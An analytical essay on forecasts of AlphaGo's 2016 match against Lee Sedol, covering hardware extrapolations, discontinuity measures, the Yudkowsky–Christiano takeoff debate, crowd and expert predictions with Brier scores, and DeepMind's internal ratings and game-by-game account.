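On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game against Lee Sedol, Brundage published an extrapolation based on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, rather than on the history of Go programs. AlphaGo had 2 seconds per move in these tests. The weakest version ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor and had an Elo rating of about 2,200. The distributed versions used up to 280 graphics processors and had ratings well over 3,000. The version with 176 graphics processors was rated 3,140.

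Brundage plotted rating against the number of graphics processors. He treated extra thinking time as extra hardware and extended the curve to the equivalent of about 5 minutes per move, which he considered closer to match conditions. The curve reached a rating of roughly 3,500, about where he placed Lee Sedol.

Five minutes is 150 times as long as 2 seconds, or about 7.2 doublings, so the 360-point gain from AlphaGo's 3,140 to 3,500 requires 50 points per doubling. DeepMind's data support that figure at the upper end of the hardware range. AlphaGo on one machine with eight graphics processors was rated 2,890, and the distributed version added 250 points with about four and a half more doublings. The gain was much larger at the lower end, where going from one graphics processor to eight added nearly 700 points in three doublings.

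The prediction depends on which part of the curve is extended. A straight line from the version with one graphics processor to the one with 176 rises by about 125 points per doubling and would put AlphaGo a little over 4,000. If the gain kept shrinking and averaged 25 points per doubling, AlphaGo would reach only about 3,320, and its expected score against a player rated 3,500 would be 26 per cent per game. Brundage said he was assuming that returns would stay about the same at higher levels of skill. He acknowledged that this might be false, but argued that a naive model is often better than none.

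He also had to assume that extra thinking time would help as much as a proportional increase in processors. That was probably cautious, because in the Pachi experiments that Grace reproduced, spreading the search over a cluster of machines improved play less than running the same number of simulations on one machine. Thinking time should therefore have helped AlphaGo more than extra machines did. The comparison with Lee was less reliable because it relied on ten games against Fan Hui, the only professional AlphaGo had played, to connect its rating to the scale for humans.

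Brundage didn't think DeepMind would rely on hardware alone. Hassabis had said at a conference that the team was improving AlphaGo in every way, and DeepMind had hired Fan Hui to help. Brundage therefore gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of beating Lee. AlphaGo won 4–1. If the players had been equal, as the curve implied, it would have had a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four of the five games. The score was more likely if AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, and DeepMind had enlarged and retrained the networks since October. The match doesn't show whether a longer search with the old networks would have been enough to win.

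Still, this extrapolation implied a win within days, while most readings of the KGS record implied one years later. Brundage relied on test results that DeepMind published in January 2016, so nobody outside the company could have made the same extrapolation in 2014.

### How many years of progress AlphaGo represented

After the match, the argument turned to whether AlphaGo had broken the trend at all. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) sets out a way to measure such breaks in years. The size of a jump is

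years ahead = (new value − last value) / (past rate per year) − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the new value is 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate if it is at least ten years ahead of trend and large if it is at least a hundred. Its researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found a jump of ten years or more in 20 of them.

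AI Impacts has completed a case study of chess but not of Go, and it has not published an estimate of how many years of earlier progress AlphaGo's jump represented. *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a notable one of four years in 2008. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes what seems to be the same jump as a bit over five years, in 2007, which shows how much these estimates depend on judgement about the trend line. It also mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

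The method does give a rough answer when applied to the ratings in DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and the distributed AlphaGo 3,140, a difference of 1,211 points, or a little over five dan at about 230 points per dan. The single-machine AlphaGo was about four dan ahead of Crazy Stone, which fits its wins when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones. DeepMind tested the programs in the same period, so the comparison needs no adjustment for elapsed time.

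At a pace of one dan a year, AlphaGo was therefore four or five years ahead, which is about as large as the jump in chess and well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At one dan every three years, the pace since 2012, it was 12 to 16 years ahead and would count as a moderate discontinuity. Counting the version of Zen that reached 7 dan in January 2016 would shrink the gap by about one dan in either case. All of these figures are for the October 2015 version of AlphaGo. The version that beat Lee was stronger, and so further ahead.

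### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly or through fast but continuous growth. AlphaGo is one of their test cases. They debated Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* in September 2021 and continued a few days later with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress.

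On the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Yudkowsky wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. The calculation above gives a decade only with the slow rate after 2012. He makes a more careful argument in a passage reproduced in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, where he grants that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology. Its ingredients had developed step by step, but those steps did not show up on a graph of Go-playing strength, and AlphaGo broke the trend on that graph. Watching the ingredients improve would therefore not have told anyone when a program would beat the best human players. Yudkowsky didn't foresee it either, and has written that he lost money betting against AlphaGo.

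In an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was "overestimating how big a jump alphago is". He asked Yudkowsky to predict what a graph of chess engines over time would look like, and whether the point when engines adopted neural evaluation would stand out on it. Christiano thought Go left room for a sudden gain because hardly anyone had invested in it. He expected smoother progress in fields where many people already spend heavily, and he expected powerful AI to come from such a field.

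Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what the trend measures. Yudkowsky means playing strength over time, while Christiano means roughly the results to expect from a given amount of money and computing, so a rise in spending can improve results steeply without breaking the trend. Brundage took a similar position in 2016. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but found it unclear whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware, because nobody had modelled one.

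Several facts support Christiano's view. DeepMind's team was several times larger than those behind earlier programs. The weakest AlphaGo in the hardware tests, which had one graphics processor, was rated only about 270 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on slightly fewer ordinary processors and no graphics processors. So on roughly similar machines, AlphaGo's lead shrinks from five dan to little more than one.

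Hardware doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's strength, however. The largest version of darkforest used 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as the one-machine AlphaGo, and was still only about as strong as Zen. The comparison is imperfect because darkforest had only 8 ordinary processors against AlphaGo's 48. Another difference was that darkforest had no value network, which made AlphaGo about two dan stronger.

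If a forecaster in 2013 had known that a company would run a Go program on 1,202 ordinary processors, nearly forty times as many as Crazy Stone used, Grace's figure of about 100 points per doubling would have led them to predict a gain of at most 530 points. AlphaGo was 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The forecast falls short mainly because it leaves out the 176 graphics processors and the networks that ran on them. Earlier MCTS programs had little use for such chips, so their record could not have shown how much the chips would help. This supports Christiano's claim that new resources mattered, but it also means that a forecaster who knew about the investment in advance would still have underestimated the result.

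Both men's accounts also leave open whether Go strength jumped inside DeepMind, a question included in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. If DeepMind's internal versions improved in many small steps, outsiders saw a jump mainly because the company published only the last one. If a single change, such as adding the value network, produced most of the gain, Yudkowsky's description would be accurate even for people who could see every version.

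## Crowd forecasts and players' predictions for the Lee Sedol match

Before the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, outsiders could study only the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, using DeepMind's paper and the records of the five formal games. To predict the result, they had to guess how much stronger the program had become in five months. Hundreds of people publicly gave a probability for the result, and many Go players predicted a score. These forecasts have a date and a definite outcome, so they are easier to check than the remarks about "ten years".

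### A forecast from December 2015

The earliest of these forecasts was about an easier feat than beating Lee. On 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, the forecasting website Metaculus asked its members whether a program would beat a professional Go player in 2016. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) received answers from 131 people, and their final combined forecast was 90 per cent.

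According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post about forecasting websites, the Metaculus forecast had risen from 30 per cent before the Fan Hui news to 90 per cent after it. It stayed below 100 because members disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. That match had also taken place in 2015, so on a strict reading of the question AlphaGo still needed another win. Metaculus settled the question as "yes" on 15 March, the day of the last game against Lee.

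A 30 per cent chance every year would make a win more likely than not within two years, since 1 − 0.7² is 51 per cent. Coulom's "maybe ten years", read as an even chance within a decade, works out at about 7 per cent a year. The Metaculus members had 19 more months of evidence than Coulom, including Facebook's progress with neural networks, and their forecast was much closer. They still thought a win in 2016 unlikely, even though AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in private.

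### The crowds on the eve of the match

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, opened its question about the match, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), on 2 February, and 571 people made 1,224 forecasts. On 8 March, the day before the first game, this crowd gave AlphaGo a 65 per cent chance of winning the match, and Metaculus gave it 64 per cent. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Good Judgment Open's final figure was 98 per cent, but its question closed three hours before the third game, when AlphaGo already led 2–0.

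If AlphaGo had the same chance in every game, a 65 per cent chance of winning at least three games out of five would mean about a 58 per cent chance per game, which would make for a close match. The 65 per cent could also come from people who expected a lopsided match but disagreed about which side would win. The Go players' predictions below suggest that many people expected a lopsided score.

Anyone can join Good Judgment Open, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Some members are superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and at least two of them thought AlphaGo had almost no chance. One started at 10 per cent and later went down to 5. He argued in comments on the site that Fan Hui had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo but would be very lucky to win one in ten against Lee. Chess computers had needed nine years to go from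 their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov, so the five months between AlphaGo's matches against Fan and Lee seemed to him "really ambitious".

He also relied on Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional who had reviewed the October games on video. Kim thought that AlphaGo timed its moves badly and misjudged how the value of stones changed during a game. He also argued that it needed games against top professionals to reach their level, and that its strength would plateau if it kept playing mostly against itself. Kim was wrong about self-play, because the version that beat Lee had learned from games that the full program played against itself.

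Another user asked why DeepMind would offer a $1 million prize and schedule the match for March, when it could have waited until April or May, if it had only a 5 per cent chance of winning. The superforecaster didn't want to read too much into the company's actions. He said his starting estimate would have been about 1 per cent, and that he had already raised it to allow for improvement since October.

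The second superforecaster gave AlphaGo 8 per cent, knowing that many others had given it 60 or more. In his Good Judgment Open comments he listed earlier questions on which the crowd had been wrong, such as the winner of the Republican caucuses in Iowa. The same user offered him a hypothetical bet that would pay off on average if AlphaGo's chance was below 40 per cent. He called it a "no-brainer" but said he wouldn't take it. He also admitted that part of the 8 per cent was "playing the game". Good Judgment Open ranks members by how much they beat the crowd, which rewards correct forecasts that differ from the crowd's, so his real estimate may have been higher.

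### What Go players predicted

At a press conference on 22 February, Lee Sedol said he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). Based on the October games, he thought AlphaGo was still slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve. He was much less sure that he would win a match held a year or two later.

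On 8 March Lee heard Hassabis explain how AlphaGo worked and became more cautious. "I now think AlphaGo can imitate human intuition a little bit," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016). He now doubted that he would win all five games but remained confident about the match, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* also reported. He said he had never thought about losing the first game, which he lost the next day.

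Other top players agreed with him. Ke Jie had predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Hyung-Gu Lynn, a specialist in Korean studies at the University of British Columbia. Ke had also said that AlphaGo couldn't beat him, China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (2016) reported after the match.

People who knew both Go and computers were less certain. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published on the day of the announcement, Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. At first she had assumed that the challenger had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, but she changed her mind after learning more about AlphaGo.

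Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the champion checkers program Chinook, said he would bet on Lee. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience, and noted that Deep Blue and its predecessors took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. He was wrong about the match, but right that AlphaGo might beat the top players within a year or two. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, had expected Fan to win, as had Fan.

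Anders Kierulf, an amateur 3 dan who develops the Go software SmartGo, gave the most detailed argument of the forecasters, in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*. Drawing on professional reviews of the October games, he found that AlphaGo read out fights very well but sometimes copied standard professional moves when the rest of the board called for a different move. One example was move 31 in the second game, which was good locally but wrong for the position as a whole. He saw no quick way to fix such mistakes, because adding one position to the training data would hardly affect a network that had learned from 30 million.

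Kierulf then wrote that by March DeepMind could train the value network on 100 million positions, improve the rollout policy and use it in retraining the value network, adjust the balance between the two, and add computing power. DeepMind went further and also enlarged the networks. Kierulf expected the March version to be "a different beast", but still bet that Lee would win the match, losing a game or two.

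Go players on an internet forum mostly voted for Lee. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), a poll started in late January, drew 113 votes, with 80 for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". The most popular scores were 4–1 and 5–0 to Lee. At least five of the votes for AlphaGo seem to have been cast after the match, because Uberdude congratulated seven people right after it for picking the exact score, but the poll now has twelve votes for that score. Without those five votes, 74 per cent of voters backed Lee.

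The South Korean public was more evenly split. Anthony Cuthbertson of Newsweek reported a Korea Press Foundation poll in which 56.3 per cent of 1,038 people thought Lee would win. This is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the 65 per cent on Good Judgment Open, which is a probability. If everyone polled had given Lee a 60 per cent chance of winning, the poll would have shown 100 per cent for Lee.

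### Why the players were wrong

The players had probably judged the October version correctly. A member of Uberdude's forum cited a ratings website that gave Fan Hui a 3 per cent chance in a game against Lee, equivalent to a gap of about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo's rating was 232 points above Fan's, which left it about 370 points below Lee. Brundage's ratings gave almost the same gap. At that gap, AlphaGo would have won about 11 per cent of games against Lee and had a 1 per cent chance of winning the match. Lee would have won 5–0 or 4–1, the scores he predicted, about nine times in ten.

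They misjudged how much AlphaGo would improve over the following five months. DeepMind had to gain 370 points, or about one and a half amateur dan, to make the match even, whereas Go programs had historically gained about one dan a year, and less than that since 2012. Professionals had studied the October games closely and had had the records since January, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016). But even a perfect reading of those games could not show how fast the program was improving. Hassabis said on 8 March that his team had concentrated on better algorithms since October, not on more hardware, which made the improvement even harder to estimate from outside.

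Forum members saw this problem at the time. Uberdude had heard that AlphaGo was at about amateur 3 dan in February 2015 and guessed that it had reached at least European 8 dan by October. That would be a gain of five ranks in eight months, and at the same rate it would gain three more by March. He expected diminishing returns, though, and thought Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1. Another member worked out three cases in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, and AlphaGo won in all of them. At a constant rate of improvement it would win 5–0, and even if it had reached a plateau it would win 3–2. Someone replied that extrapolation is "fun - not so much more". That criticism was fair because the starting point was a remark from a talk, but the member's calculation predicted the right winner.

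A third member asked why DeepMind had played Fan Hui in October. The member reasoned that if the team had no deadline, it would have waited until training stopped helping, and the March version would be only slightly better than the October one. If Google had hurried the team, perhaps to get ahead of Facebook, AlphaGo might still have a lot to gain. The member did not know which was true and declined to guess.

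The better forecasts therefore depended on evidence from outside the games. DeepMind had chosen the opponent and the date, and it knew how strong its current version was. Kierulf mentioned this but gave it less weight than the weaknesses he had seen on the board. Strong players had more to say about those weaknesses than the general public did, which may have made them more confident in a judgement that was already five months out of date. Hajin Lee and Lee Sedol both raised their opinion of AlphaGo after learning about the program itself.

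### Forecasts during and after the match

On 10 March, after play had begun, The News Nigeria's *Man v Machine* (2016) quoted Ke Jie as saying he had underestimated AlphaGo. He still gave himself a 60 per cent chance against it, but thought it might beat all human players in a few years or "even a few months". After the match, he told reporters that he could still win but his chances were shrinking. He lost to AlphaGo Master 3–0 in May 2017.

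Metaculus forecasters moved further than Ke did. After AlphaGo had won the first two games, 73 people gave Lee a 25 per cent chance on the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* If his chance was the same in each game, that is about 9 per cent per game, or a gap of 400 Elo points in AlphaGo's favour. Forecasts ranged from 10 to 59 per cent. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee lost the third game and won the fourth on 13 March, after what commentators called a brilliant move 78 and a mistake by AlphaGo in reply.

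The forecast gave Lee's win a 25 per cent chance, so the win does not show that the forecast was unreasonable. But two losses were weak evidence for a 400-point gap, since a player loses the first two games to an equal opponent a quarter of the time. By January 2017, AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games, and the crowd had better grounds for confidence. In Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), 181 people put the chance at 1 per cent, and no human beat AlphaGo that year.

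### Yudkowsky's recollection of 20 per cent

In a 2021 debate with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee, according to the transcript by Christiano and colleagues. He had not disagreed at the time, but as the match approached he became nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it, because he no longer trusted them to know more than he did. He later described AlphaGo as a case where the superforecasters "did already suck once".

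A reader checked this against the two websites, found figures of 65 and 64 per cent, and called Yudkowsky's statement false. The reader thought the error mattered because part of Yudkowsky's argument rests on AlphaGo having surprised good forecasters. Yudkowsky replied that he had bet his own money on the match and would be surprised to have remembered it so badly. He pointed out that both websites were open to everyone, and said he had meant superforecasters. He linked to one forecaster's comment as an example, but acknowledged that his memory of having read it might be false.

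The forecasts of 5 and 8 per cent on Good Judgment Open show that some superforecasters were at least as doubtful as Yudkowsky remembered, but not what superforecasters believed as a group. Nobody in the exchange gave an average. The reader accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a smaller group, and added that a fairly large share of people on Metaculus had chosen about 20 per cent, while more than 80 per cent had chosen something higher.

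Another participant thought the correction made little difference, because AlphaGo had still surprised forecasters, only earlier, when the Fan Hui result came out. The rise from 30 to 90 per cent on Metaculus supports this. However, that question covered only 2016, and someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance this year may well expect it next year. The date of the Fan Hui result surprised forecasters who learned of it, and most of them then expected AlphaGo to beat Lee too.

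### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. AlphaGo won, so a forecast that gave it a 65 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12, while 50 per cent scores 0.25 and 20 per cent scores 0.64. Some websites add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes this version for questions with several outcomes.

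| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd, before the Fan Hui news | A program beats a professional in 2016 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Metaculus crowd, at the close | The same | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | AlphaGo beats Lee | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Hajin Lee, January | The same | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Superforecasters, as Yudkowsky recalled them | The same | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
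| Second superforecaster, February | The same | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| First superforecaster, February | The same | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Metaculus crowd, after two games | Lee wins at least one of the last three | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that superforecasters average 0.086 on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. The crowd's score of 0.12 is hard to compare with that average because it depends on the result of one match. The same 65 per cent forecast would have scored a much worse 0.42 if Lee had won.

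One match is also weak evidence of whose judgement was better. AlphaGo's win was 3.25 times as likely if its true chance was 65 per cent as if it was 20 per cent. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the match should therefore have given the higher one a probability of about 76 per cent afterwards, and the lower one about 24 per cent. Telling 65 per cent from 50 per cent is harder still. Even if 65 per cent were exactly right every time, a forecaster who always said it would need about 160 separate questions of this kind before their average lead over one who always said 50 per cent reached twice the standard error.

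## What DeepMind expected of its own programs

Outsiders had to guess how much AlphaGo had improved between October 2015 and March 2016, but DeepMind could measure it by playing each new version against an older one as often as it liked. The team had no result against anyone as strong as Lee Sedol, however, and a program's record against its earlier versions can be a misleading guide to how it will do against a person.

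### An early bet, and the choice of date

AlphaGo began as an attempt by David Silver, Aja Huang and an intern, Chris Maddison, to find out whether a neural network could judge a Go position without search. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver recalled that the team had bet on whether such a network could beat a dan-level player. A player of that strength had just joined the team, and the network beat him. Silver had bet on the network but still found the result "profoundly surprising", and from then on he thought it inevitable that a program would reach the level of the world champion.

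*Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) says the project began in 2013 and Maddison arrived in 2014. Coulom gave his estimate of "maybe ten years" at about that time, before DeepMind had published anything on Go. Silver's belief didn't include a date, so it doesn't contradict Coulom's estimate.

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, DeepMind had to decide whether and when to challenge a top player, which Silver called a difficult decision. The team looked at how fast AlphaGo was improving, estimated when it would pass the best human, and scheduled the match accordingly. Yamashita had made the same kind of extrapolation from the history of Go programs, but DeepMind used data from its own unpublished versions.

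### Version 18 against version 13

In talks after the match, DeepMind showed a chart of its internal ratings. The version that beat Fan Hui, v13, was rated a little above 3,000, and the version that played in Seoul, v18, was rated near 4,500. The chart carried a warning that the ratings came from self-play. In games between the two versions, v18 won more than half even when v13 started with three or four handicap stones.

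The two results do not quite agree. A rise from 3,140 to 4,500 is 1,360 points, a gap at which v13 would win about one even game in 2,500. At about 230 points per dan, three or four stones are worth only 690 to 920 points, which would put v18 between 3,830 and 4,060. That range may be too low. v18 won more than half of the handicap games, so the true gap was larger than the handicap. A stone is also probably worth more between strong programs than between amateurs on KGS, because strong programs waste less of an early lead. By either estimate, v18 had gained far more than the 370 points that v13 needed to match Lee.

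Besides larger and better trained networks, v18 had faster hardware. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the Seoul version ran on 48 TPUs instead of 176 graphics processors, which let it evaluate positions faster during the search. The TPUs' power rating was about a quarter of that of the graphics processors (Google DeepMind, 2017).

The team also tuned the program shortly before the Lee match. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) describes how the team tuned the settings that control play, three to ten at a time. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. The team measured each candidate's win rate over a number of games against a baseline version. Tuning raised the latest version's win rate from 50 to 66.5 per cent, a gain of about 120 Elo points, or a third of v13's deficit against Lee.

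With 1,000 games, a win rate of 66.5 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so DeepMind could use these tests to tell reliably which of two versions was better. But playing more games could not show whether the improvement would carry over to a human opponent. The only link to humans was the match with Fan Hui, and eight wins in ten games gave only a rough estimate of AlphaGo's strength. One standard error either side of 80 per cent runs from 67 to 93 per cent, or from about 130 to 440 Elo points above Fan.

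### What Maddison and Silver said

Just after the final game, Maddison said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that a program's wins against other programs measure its strength, but that it is hard to know whether the measure is accurate until the program plays a human. The Fan Hui games were the team's "anchor" for October, but for March "we didn't know its ability now, calibrated against a human player" of Lee's strength. He said internal tests had still given the team confidence in its chances. By the same account, professionals who studied the October games had given AlphaGo a 5 to 10 per cent chance of winning each game against Lee.

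Silver said in the 2020 interview that just before the match, everyone on the team held out one finger for each game they expected AlphaGo to win. The guesses varied widely, and Silver held out four.

He guessed that AlphaGo would win 4–1 because the team had found a delusion in about one game in five. A delusion was the team's word for a gap in AlphaGo's understanding of a position, lasting tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far better than any human when it had no delusion, but it played far below human level when it had one.

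Both men were speaking after they knew the result, Silver four years after. People tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were, so Silver's memory of guessing 4–1, the exact score, deserves some suspicion. But he gave a reason for his guess that doesn't depend on the outcome, and Maddison had already mentioned the team's confidence in 2016. Silver didn't report anyone else's guess, so the team's average expectation is unknown.

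DeepMind's public statement on the eve of the match, Hassabis's post for Google on 8 March, was less informative. It set out the conditions (even games, two hours for each player and three extra periods of 60 seconds) but gave no odds. In 2025 Silver told Hurley that AlphaGo "had come in as a massive underdog". This fits what Go players thought, but not the forecasting websites' odds, which made AlphaGo a modest favourite, or Silver's own four-finger prediction.

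### From ratings to match scores

The internal evidence gives two estimates of AlphaGo's chance of winning each game against Lee. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, the Elo formula gives a program rated 4,500 an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−2.5)), or 99.7 per cent. Silver's rule of thumb, which doesn't use ratings, gives 80 per cent if AlphaGo won every game without a delusion and lost every game with one.

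| Basis | When it became public | AlphaGo's chance per game | 5–0 | 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' view of the October games | Before the match | 5–10% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |
| v18's self-play rating, about 4,500 | After the match | 99.7% | 98% | 2% |
| v18's handicap games, taken as 3,830 to 4,060 | After the match | 87–96% | 50–82% | 37–16% |
| A delusion in one game in five | 2020 | 80% | 33% | 41% |
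| Rating in the AlphaGo Zero paper, 3,739 | October 2017 | 80% | 33% | 41% |

The last row was not a forecast, because Silver and colleagues included the result of the Lee match when they calculated the rating of 3,739. Four wins in five games against a player rated 3,500 would alone give a rating of 3,741. The published rating therefore cannot confirm Silver's prediction of the score, even though both give 80 per cent.

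Lee's rating is also uncertain. Brundage and a forum post, *New version of AlphaGo trained only by playing itself beats existing AlphaGo*, both put it at roughly 3,500. A table in another forum discussion, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, lists it at about 3,600. If Lee was rated 3,600 and AlphaGo 3,739, AlphaGo's chance of winning falls to 69 per cent per game and 82 per cent for the match. AlphaGo's self-play rating still implies a chance of more than 99 per cent per game.

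Lee's one win is therefore strong evidence that the 4,500 rating overstated AlphaGo's strength against him. A 4–1 score was about 26 times as likely if AlphaGo had an 80 per cent chance of winning each game as if it had a 99.7 per cent chance. After DeepMind included results against humans, the rating gap between the October and March versions shrank from about 1,360 points to 595.

Delusions may account for much of the difference. If a program has a delusion in one game in five but loses only one game in 2,500 to its predecessor, at most one delusion in 500 leads to a loss. Yet Silver thought that delusions were disastrous against a top human. Both can be true if v13 misjudged the same positions as v18 and so failed to take advantage, which is plausible because the two versions had much in common. A self-play rating does not reflect weaknesses that a program shares with its opponent.

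### The first three games

According to Google's running account, the first game, on 9 March, was level throughout. Lee attacked aggressively and had almost 30 minutes left at the end, while AlphaGo used nearly all its time. Late in the game AlphaGo invaded an area that Lee had counted as his own, and Silver remembers Lee's face dropping. DeepMind's engineers could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances, but the commentators could not. By one observer's account, about three hours into the game Hassabis was sure of winning, while Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional commentating on the game, still thought it very close. Lee resigned half an hour later.

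The second game became famous for AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some onlookers thought Huang, who was placing the stones for AlphaGo, had made a mistake. According to Hurley, AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

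Move 37 is relevant to Kierulf's complaint that AlphaGo sometimes copied standard moves where they didn't fit. Maddison explained that the search starts from the human preferences in the policy network but can overcome them if other moves lead to better results. It did so with Move 37. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He said he had thought of it as a machine calculating probabilities until he saw the move.

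It is less clear how much the move contributed to the win. Silver says it created the pattern in the centre that won the game. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean commentator, attributed Lee's loss to endgame mistakes he made when short of time. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) singled out move 37 as the play that demonstrated AI's potential.

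In the third game Lee tested a known weakness of older programs. He was losing when he started a ko, a fight over a stone that the players could capture back and forth forever. To prevent this, the rules make each player move elsewhere before retaking it. Silver recalled that Lee created a double ko out of nothing, and that no Go program had ever handled one correctly. The team didn't know whether AlphaGo would handle it, but it did, and won after 176 moves.

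With three wins in three games, the match was decided, and the results so far fitted every row of the table except the first.

### Game 4 and the search for a bug

AlphaGo led for the first half of the fourth game, on 13 March. Lee then played move 78, a wedge between two black stones in the centre. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, and Lee won after 180 moves. Maddison reported that AlphaGo had given move 78 a one in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as for its own move 37.

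The way the search works may explain why such a low probability mattered for Lee's move 78 but not for AlphaGo's move 37. The search bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability, so an untried move at one in 10,000 gets a bonus 3,000 times smaller than one at 30 per cent. When AlphaGo chose move 37, every simulation started from the position on the board, and a long search could reach even a move with a tiny bonus. Lee's move 78 was a possible reply further down the tree, where each position gets only a share of the simulations.

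That would explain why AlphaGo didn't anticipate move 78, but not why it made a mistake at move 79, when move 78 was already on the board. Silver put the loss down to a delusion, in which AlphaGo could not fully understand the position that followed. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances then collapsed and it began to play strange moves, probably because all its options looked about equally likely to lose. Maddison was more cautious straight after the match, and said it was hard to tell exactly which weakness had led to the loss.

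The team suspected a fault after the loss. Silver cancelled the next day's outings, and the team looked for a bug but found none. "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," Ioannis Antonoglou, another member of the team, told Hurley. Silver had predicted one loss from a delusion, but a failure rate learned from past games could not show what caused this particular loss, so the team still had to rule out an ordinary programming error.

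One loss in five games is also weak evidence for Silver's rate. At that rate, AlphaGo would have had a 41 per cent chance of losing exactly one of the five games to a delusion. The chance would have been 20 per cent at a rate of one game in 20, and 16 per cent at one game in two.

Lee's win remained the best-known part of the match for many people. When Hassabis presented Lee with a plaque in Seoul in April 2026, The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) recalled the match for both that win and the progress of AI.

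### The false alarm in game 5

In the final game, on 15 March, the team made the opposite error. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Silver says the team was convinced that AlphaGo was again badly misjudging the position. AlphaGo predicted a win throughout. The team realised that it had been right only in the last few moves, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

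Silver concluded that designers should trust a system that judges better than they do. Game 4, played two days earlier, is an obvious objection, because AlphaGo had also predicted a win in that game and lost. The team's difficulty was that a weaker player can't always tell a delusion from a brilliant move.

When AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake, it was hard to tell whether the cause was a delusion or the move was actually good. As a rough calculation, suppose that a delusion occurs in one game in five and always produces an apparent mistake, and that AlphaGo's good moves look like mistakes, as move 37 did, in a quarter of the other games. Out of 100 games, 20 would then have an apparent mistake caused by a delusion, and another 20 would have one that was really a good move. The chance that an apparent mistake came from a delusion would be even, so the team had reason to worry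 about a delusion but not to be convinced of one.

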